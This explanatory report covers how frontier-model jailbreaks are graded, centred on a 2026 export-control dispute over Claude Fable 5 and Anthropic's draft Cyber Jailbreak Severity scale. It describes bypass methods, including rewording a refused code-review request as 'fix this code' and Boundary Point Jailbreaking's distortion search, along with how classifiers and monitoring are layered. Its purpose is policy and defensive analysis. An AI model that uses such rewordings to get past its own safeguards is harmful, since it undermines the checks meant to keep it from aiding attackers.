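# How governments and AI developers grade and respond to safeguard bypasses in frontier models

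## What is a safeguard bypass, and why is its seriousness hard to judge?

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a technique that makes an AI model give help its developer has tried to block. Bypasses are most concerning in frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because these models can do expert work for non-experts. Some bypasses yield only what a search engine would also return, while others could help someone break into a hospital's network.

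In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over one reported bypass. Anthropic noted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that there was no agreed standard for which bypasses developers should deal with first or when governments should act. Several groups are working on severity frameworks, which are published methods for grading how serious a bypass is, and Anthropic has published a draft five-level scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. What any such scale measures depends on what the safeguards are and what they block. Most of the public detail about Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in their reputation.

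### The layers around a deployed model

Developers use several defences, so a request that gets past one may still fail at the next. Engineers call this defence in depth. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists safety classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. Most chatbot users have seen such a refusal.

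Safety classifiers are smaller, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model that followed Fable 5 in September, describes a two-stage check for cyber misuse. First, a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and escalates any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained for the purpose then examines the escalated exchange, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the exchange is blocked. SC Media reported a two-stage design for the original Fable 5 as well. On most interfaces, when Fable is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post of 9 June 2026 that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

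Access controls determine who gets which version of a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 comes without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic at first gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations that do defensive security work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement, in which products run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested fix for a flaw. The customer cannot prompt the model directly, and Anthropic sees the most risk in direct prompting.

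Monitoring happens after the model has answered, so it cannot take back a harmful answer, but it can shorten the time a bypass stays useful. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests that may each look innocent. At launch, Anthropic described the goal as making the most serious bypasses "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

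A bypass may defeat some of these layers but not others. This is one reason a screenshot of a forbidden answer is weak evidence of danger, because it cannot show whether monitoring would have caught the user later.

### Why cybersecurity is the hard case

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something its owner does not want. A company's security team looks for vulnerabilities to repair them, while a criminal looks for the same ones to break in, and their requests to a model may be identical. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, Stokel-Walker (2026) presented this as the dilemma that the June shutdown had exposed. The requests differ in who is asking and with whose permission, and a classifier usually cannot check either.

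Blocking all cybersecurity requests, though simple, would hurt defenders. Security professionals have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic points out that the US government has taken the same position. Disclosure still carries risk, because attackers can sometimes work backwards from a public report or a repair to an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four categories and trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell them apart.

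| Category | What places a use there | Example | Intended handling in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | High potential for harm, but part of professional security work | Developing an exploit | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
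| Low-risk dual use | Use tends towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Core defensive or IT work with little chance of abuse | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

Requests on the same subject can fall into different categories. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, while debugging it is prohibited. Defenders regularly practise techniques for evading detection, but Anthropic prohibits help with them because they appear so often in real attacks.

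Searching for a vulnerability counts as low-risk dual use if other widely available models or tools can find it. If only Fable 5 can find it, the search is high-risk and Anthropic wants it blocked. The right category for a request therefore depends partly on what other models and tools can do at the time, which can't be determined from the request alone.

Anthropic has also changed what its safeguards block. Fable 5.1 lets every user search for vulnerabilities in source code, which is what programmers write, but still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the form in which most software ships. The company reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. As a result, some searches that required a bypass in June no longer required one by September.

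### The safety margin

Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer that wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

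Users notice the margin when safeguards interrupt reasonable questions. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article for security practitioners, describes using Fable 5 to look up recent literature on jailbreaks. The classifier intervened, and Opus 4.8 took over.

The width of the margin is a policy choice that can change quickly. At launch, Fable 5 routed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It has been more cautious in cybersecurity, again choosing a wide margin for Fable 5.1 and citing the model's greater cyber capabilities, although the newer classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

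### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

With the margin in view, Anthropic separates bypasses by how far past the boundary they reach.

In a minor bypass, a user gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the answer lies within the safety margin. Suppose the classifier blocks a request to list the publicly visible services on a company's network, and a user finds a way to get the list anyway. The safeguard has failed, but the user has learned only what an ordinary scanning tool would have shown.

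A narrow harmful bypass gets past the margin and unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. It might get the model to write one type of malware but not to do anything else harmful. Anthropic considers such bypasses typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker who can do only one thing is limited. A real intrusion tends to involve several steps, from finding a way in to moving through the network and taking data out.

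Developers worry most about universal bypasses, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours, so that a single technique could serve an attacker at every one of those steps. Before launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal bypass of Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial window. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered one, which is encouraging but limited evidence, since the public had by then had access to the model for about three days. In September the company said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic's example of a "critical" bypass is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, so this statement might not cover a universal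 bypass that took months of specialist work.

The vocabulary has not settled, even within one company. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with a model "as if its safeguards were not present", and contrasted it with "more minor" ones that work only in very limited contexts or need adapting to each new situation. Under that wording, a narrow bypass that produced working malware could count as minor. Three weeks later the company used "minor" for bypasses that stay in the margin, which classifies them by harm instead of breadth, though it added that a minor bypass may sometimes stray into "ambiguously harmful behavior". The category is therefore least clear for dual-use work, where most of the disagreements occur.

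### How two observers can disagree about one output

Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for AI jailbreaks, announced on X that the model had been "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots and reported getting useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the material did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, concluded instead that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

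Both sides can accept every screenshot as genuine and still disagree about how serious a bypass is, because they may be applying different tests. One test is whether the model answered a question on a subject that its safeguards are supposed to cover. Another is whether the answer contained anything dangerous. The two tests would mostly give the same result if there were no safety margin, but they often give different results when the margin is wide. An outsider who sees only the answer cannot tell where the developer had drawn the boundary. The handover to Opus 4.8 adds to the confusion, since the weaker model may have written an answer that appears in a Fable 5 session.

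People also disagree about what the safeguards are for. Pliny released what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation begins. Anthropic does not try to prevent such releases and publishes its system prompts itself, but to an outsider the release can look like a security breach.

The bypass behind the June order raised the same difficulty with more at stake. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that showed how to exploit one. The government considered this grounds for export controls, while Anthropic considered it a "borderline case" that involved only routine defensive work and argued that weaker models could do the same.

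Both the people who break safeguards and the developers who build them have an interest in how serious a bypass appears. People who specialise in breaking safeguards gain attention when they announce a success, and a developer that calls a bypass minor is relying on a boundary that it drew and can move. A better measure of seriousness is capability gain, or uplift, which is what the output gave an attacker beyond what existing tools, models and information already provided. The number of reported bypasses is a poor substitute because, other things being equal, a developer that widens its safety margin creates more opportunities for minor bypasses while making the harmful ones harder to reach.

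### The comparison with software flaws

Software security has for years had a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 according to its principal technical characteristics. Scores correspond to levels such as low, medium, high and critical, which help organisations decide what to repair first, as The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) explains. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, maintains the standard. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) describes the current version, which has four groups of metrics. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time and across users, the Threat group covers those that change over time, and the Environmental group covers a particular user's circumstances. The Supplemental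 group adds context without altering the score. A vendor and a hospital in different countries can use the result to discuss the same flaw in the same terms.

Anthropic cites CVSS as a precedent for grading bypasses, but the analogy is imperfect. A software vendor can usually correct the faulty code, and customers who install the patch no longer have the flaw. Repairing a safeguard only lowers the chance that a bypass works, and it has side effects. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

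The other difference is that bypasses are harder to eliminate. No software is free of flaws either, but engineers can list the known ones and fix them one at a time. People can word the same request to a model in endlessly many ways, so no developer expects a model to resist every bypass. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible", and Resilient Cyber notes similar acknowledgements from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The same article reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof establishes that some bypass will always exist, but how hard it is to find and how much harm it unlocks can still vary enormously between models.

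## What happened when the US government acted on a bypass in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. By Friday night it had taken both models offline for every customer. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

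Much of the public record of these weeks comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic or Amazon. All of them had an interest in how the events were reported, and their accounts conflict on some basic facts.

### The days before the order

Anthropic and the Trump administration distrusted each other well before June. Earlier in the year, the company had refused a Pentagon contract that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out using them for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026). David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, has denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls.

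A dispute over who could use Mythos may have contributed to the order. Anthropic had released the first Mythos model to selected organisations in April, and the government later approved a list of 111 more, many of them overseas. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 others. According to the Washington Post, whose reporting Herrera and Nolan summarise, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

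The White House says it threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks before the June order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the firm's access without any such threat. If the Post is right about the NSA, some officials wanted controls before anyone had reported a bypass of Fable 5, so the seriousness of the bypass cannot fully explain the order.

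Accounts of the launch also differ. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. Officials complained that the company had failed to honour an executive order on AI and cybersecurity from earlier that month, although testing under the order was voluntary. Multiple sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

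Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 soon after the launch, and its researchers found a way past the cyber safeguards. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also stressed that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him.

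Two sources familiar with Amazon gave this version, which makes the warning look almost accidental. But a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, as Nolan notes. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often consult the company about security risks.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business reported that five other companies had also found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Neither outlet named the companies. Anthropic said on Friday that, as far as it understood, the government had received only one potential bypass.

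### Two accounts of 12 June

Officials describe the order as a last resort. They say they spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that on one call Bessent told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he was making a bad decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on X the next day that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

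People close to Anthropic say the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. They say that in the conversations that followed, Amodei and other executives explained that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results, and that nobody refused to fix anything.

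Anthropic gave its account that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that the directive had arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it identified a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

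Accounts also conflict on where Amodei was. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Both accounts agree that Anthropic argued the finding was not serious and kept the models running until the letter came. Although Anthropic complained about missing detail, Amazon had already told it about the finding, and it had a research paper on the technique, which it had passed to an outside expert. It lacked an explanation of why the government considered the technique dangerous and what repair would be enough.

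The officials' account also has a weakness. Anthropic needed more than two weeks of work with the government to produce a fix that officials accepted, so demanding that it fix the bypass within hours meant, in practice, demanding that it withdraw the model.

The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department administers export controls. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available outside the US or to any foreign national. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

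The letter did not forbid American customers from using Fable 5, but Lutnick seems to have intended for them to lose access too. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Lawyers and export control experts doubted that the law Lutnick relied on covers a model that people only use remotely.

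Officials gave several reasons for the order, and the reasons imply different conditions for lifting it:

- Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- Sacks wanted Anthropic to repair the bypass.
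- An official told Axios for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks.
- The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a source told Albergotti for *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). It was unclear how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic said that officials had not raised it in their conversations about the bypass.

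A better classifier would meet Sacks's demand, but it would do nothing about a leak of Mythos or the state of the government's own defences.

### What Amazon's researchers got the model to do

The technique consisted mostly of rewording a request. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, founder and chief executive of the security company Luta Security, gives the fullest public description. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced repairs. The researchers turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

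Moussouris mentions only test scripts, while Anthropic says the model in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both may be describing the same code, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop, but neither confirms this.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that an attacker could therefore use this harmless-sounding request to find flaws in someone else's code. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker could have found the same flaws anyway.

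Anthropic tested this by giving the tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4, several older Claude models and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the company's cheapest line. By this evidence, the capability gain from the outputs in Amazon's report was close to zero. A US order to Anthropic also cannot stop an attacker from using a Chinese model such as Kimi.

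The comparison has limits. Anthropic badly wanted its product back on the market, and its announcement omitted the prompts, the number of attempts and the success rates. More fundamentally, the weaker models succeeded on the code that Amazon's researchers chose, where the flaws were either already public or planted.

Attackers would want a Mythos-class model mainly because it can find flaws nobody else has found. If "fix this code" also got Fable 5 to repair flaws of that kind, the prompt would be much more useful to an attacker than it was in Amazon's examples. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its evidence is the comparison on Amazon's examples. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Those tests might have covered harder cases, but Axios reported no results from them.

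Moussouris had read the paper, which Anthropic shared with her privately when it asked for her opinion. She wrote in mid-June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it. She does not say in her post whether Anthropic paid her. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

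Moussouris concluded that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She goes further than Anthropic, which accepts that the researchers got past a safeguard but says the result fell within the safety margin. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model less useful for defence. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* presents the extra false alarms from Anthropic's repaired classifier as the damage she had warned about.

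Her review is valuable because she could check the paper against Anthropic's description of it. However, it is one person's judgement, and Anthropic chose her. She says she read the paper but does not report repeating its experiments. The administration's reported reaction did not address her technical points. Axios wrote that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement worsened relations with Anthropic.

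Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could do similar work (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). According to Moussouris, colleagues who signed had not yet read the paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of what practitioners see other models do every day, but it does not independently confirm Anthropic's tests.

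Much of the evidence stayed private throughout the dispute. People who had seen it described Amazon's finding, but the public did not have the full report, the results of the government's tests, or the findings of the five other companies that contacted officials. The known outputs look minor, but outsiders can't rule out that officials had seen something worse.

### Pliny's separate claim

In the same few days, Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and this claim is easy to confuse with Amazon's finding. Pliny posted publicly and covered several subjects, while Amazon's researchers worked only on software flaws and their report went privately to Anthropic and the government. Anthropic denied that Pliny had shown a bypass. It accepted that Amazon's technique worked but disputed how much it mattered.

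CyberScoop wrote that the administration was reportedly alarmed by claims from Amazon "and another cybersecurity researcher", whom the article did not name. The researcher could be Pliny, but the detailed accounts from officials and people close to the companies trace the order to Amazon's report, and none mentions Pliny's screenshots.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met with officials at the Commerce Department and with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The talks ended with the controls still in place and no clear next step, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, which relays a report in Wired.

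One obstacle was that nobody had defined an acceptable repair. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that, failing this, Anthropic might need to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which is hard to turn into an engineering target. By 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were also discussing a shared framework for judging future bypasses.

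Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning, a US official told Axios, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, judged its changes insufficient and prompted further fixes. The heads of the agencies involved then approved the changes one by one.

Anthropic describes CAISI's view as much more favourable. It says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since very strong safeguards can still fall short of what an agency wants. But without a published criterion, nobody outside the talks can tell what the first changes lacked or why the later ones were enough.

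On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. A new letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So the model without cyber safeguards returned first, while the one with them stayed off the market. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted a classifier. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

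The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick's letter tied the decision to Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The terms, as reported, don't specify how serious a bypass would have to be for the department to do so.

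### The missing threshold

Officials looked mainly at the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic looked at what the bypass gave an attacker beyond what other available models already offered. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would need to go through the government. Sacks similarly argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit, which hardly matters by the administration's test but is close to decisive by Anthropic's.

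Neither approach gives a usable threshold by itself. If any bypass of a sufficiently capable model justifies withdrawing it, no such model can stay on sale, because developers cannot rule out every bypass. Anthropic made this objection on the night of the order, writing that the same standard would essentially halt new model launches across the industry. Anthropic's own test measures only the outputs someone has already obtained, but a technique may be capable of more. There was no agreement on how large a capability gain should trigger a withdrawal, who should measure it, or how much time a developer should get to fix the bypass first.

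Some critics of the order accepted that the government may sometimes need to act. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted but require clear rules and consistent standards.

Those rules were still missing later in the summer. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) warned that developers might delay releases and customers might avoid building US models into critical work if the government could restrict American models "based on non-public requirements at any time and with no notice".

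## How does the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale grade a bypass?

Within days of Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that would let developers and governments describe a bypass in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. It worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners and asked for outside criticism. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a similar rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

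Graders using Anthropic's scale score a bypass on four axes, add the scores and convert the total into a level. They may then raise the level but not lower it. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a bypass that got a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus would need a different scale.

### The four axes

Capability gain and breadth describe what a bypass gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem. The table combines the July draft with the shorter outline Anthropic gave on 30 June.

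| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or types of attack |
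| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public or very easy to find |

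Capability gain depends on a baseline, which is the tools and information an attacker already has. Anthropic's examples are vulnerability scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software large amounts of odd input to see what makes it crash) and public collections of exploits. The June outline also counted other AI models if they were widely available.

Anthropic also rates capability gain lower for techniques that produce many false positives. Suppose a bypass gets a model to list 200 suspected flaws in a program, of which three are real. An attacker would need an expert to pick out the three, and the model was supposed to supply that expert judgement.

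The draft gives more weight to helping experts than to helping beginners. This is debatable, because a technique that let thousands of beginners do what professionals can already do might cause more total harm than one that made a few professionals faster. The draft leaves some room for such cases, because a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task takes (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

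A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. Attackers can use a broader technique for more steps of an attack and reuse it against many targets. A universal bypass would score at or near the top of this axis. In its statement on the night of the June order, Anthropic wrote that people would probably find universal bypasses eventually, so it expects graders to need the high scores.

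Discoverability can change more suddenly than any other axis. A bypass that a researcher reports privately may score 0, but if someone posts the same prompt on a public forum the next day, it gets the maximum score, even though the model hasn't changed. Mitchell mentions techniques between these extremes that testers could find with a standard amount of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to look for weaknesses).

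Automated attacks are harder to place on these axes. The American think tank CNAS (2026) describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses and adds random distortions until some versions get through. The attacker uses the proportion that gets through to measure how well an attack is working, and refines the attack while gradually removing the distortion.

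Ease of weaponization is supposed to measure human effort, and software can make most of the many attempts the search takes, so the number of attempts alone may not justify a low score. The discoverability score depends on whether the grader scores the search method, which anyone can read about, or a particular prompt it produced, which might be known only to the people who ran the search.

### Why hacking skill and prompting skill have separate scores

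Capability gain concerns expertise in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models and getting around their safeguards. Anthropic notes that a bypass can score high on one and low on the other.

An attacker might spend three weeks in long, carefully built conversations to get a model to write an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular browser. The capability gain is very high, since few people could have written the exploit themselves, but the ease is low. Another user might type one sentence and get a textbook example of SQL injection, an old attack that inserts database commands into a website's input fields. That bypass is extremely easy, but the capability gain is low because anyone could have found the same example in a tutorial.

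A single score for "skill required" would put both cases somewhere in the middle and hide who could use the bypass. Many capable hackers have little practice in tricking classifiers, and people with that practice may not know how to use an exploit.

The separation is less clear in the detailed definition of ease of weaponization, where Anthropic asks how much effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to producing "a working attack". Some of that work is prompting, but some may be ordinary hacking. For example, a model might produce a proof of concept (code that shows a flaw is real) on the first try, but an attacker might then need weeks to make the code work reliably against a real target. Graders would give this bypass a high score if they looked at the prompting, but a low one if they looked at the remaining engineering.

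*CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of how language models handle cyber requests that could serve attackers or defenders, measures the engineering separately. Its four-level Task Weaponization Score estimates how much work remains between a minimally sufficient answer and real unauthorised impact, from TWS-1 (the most work) to TWS-4 (the least). The levels follow the stages by which attackers usually turn a raw vulnerability into a working exploit, and the scores correlated with weaponization in the study.

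The two measures assess different things. The Task Weaponization Score rates a request, regardless of how hard it was to get the model to comply. Two requests for a proof of concept can score differently even when both concern very severe vulnerabilities, because one answer may leave an attacker with far less work to do than the other. Anthropic could add a similar score, either as a fifth axis or as part of capability gain, and then use ease of weaponization only for prompting.

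### From four scores to one level

The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is 0, stop and record the bypass as CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.
3. Add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Decide whether the real risk is higher than the provisional level suggests, and if so, raise it.

Anthropic put the full scoring rubrics and the cut-offs between levels in tables. The surrounding text gives the top score for capability gain (4) and describes what earns 0 or full marks on some of the other axes, but it does not state the cut-offs. Mitchell's article adds only that a total of 0 is informational and that the highest totals are critical. The published wording is therefore enough to estimate a bypass's score on each axis, but not to tell which of the middle levels a given total falls into.

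Anthropic lists some reasons for raising a level and says that there may be others:

- **A single output is dangerous enough to need a response.** The example is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. This can justify a higher level even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.
- **No repair is likely soon.** The bypass may exploit a fundamental capability of the model, which would take a long time to patch.
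- **The bypass combines with other open findings.** One technique might find vulnerabilities and another might write exploits for them, so that together they are materially worse than either one alone.

Each of these covers something the sum misses. A technique that finds one severe vulnerability gets no points for breadth. None of the axes measures how long a repair would take, and graders score each bypass separately.

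The axes also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. The newsletter says the framework should account for what systems and data the model can reach and what it can do without a human. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent of the Environmental metrics in CVSS, so a CJS level describes the technique in general, and a hospital or bank would have to work out its own exposure. Resilient Cyber predicts that most organisations won't do this, because most didn't with CVSS.

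The axes also don't measure whether attackers are already using a bypass. In June, Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a bypass that someone was already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Two bypasses might get identical scores on all four axes even if criminals are using only one of them. A grader could presumably raise the level of the one in use, though active use is not among the listed reasons for doing so.

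### What adding the scores implies

Adding scores looks crude, but it fits a scale whose levels are exponential. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". If each axis score is the logarithm of some underlying quantity, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the quantities:

log G + log B + log E + log D = log (G × B × E × D)

In this formula, G is the size of the capability gain, B is the number of things the technique works on, E is how easily people can use it, and D is how many people can get it.

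Multiplying makes sense for this kind of harm. If twice as many attackers know a technique, one would expect roughly twice as many attacks, and if each attack is also three times as damaging, the total harm is about six times as great. Anthropic does not say what one point stands for, but if a point on any axis stood for a doubling, a bypass whose total is three points higher would be eight times as serious.

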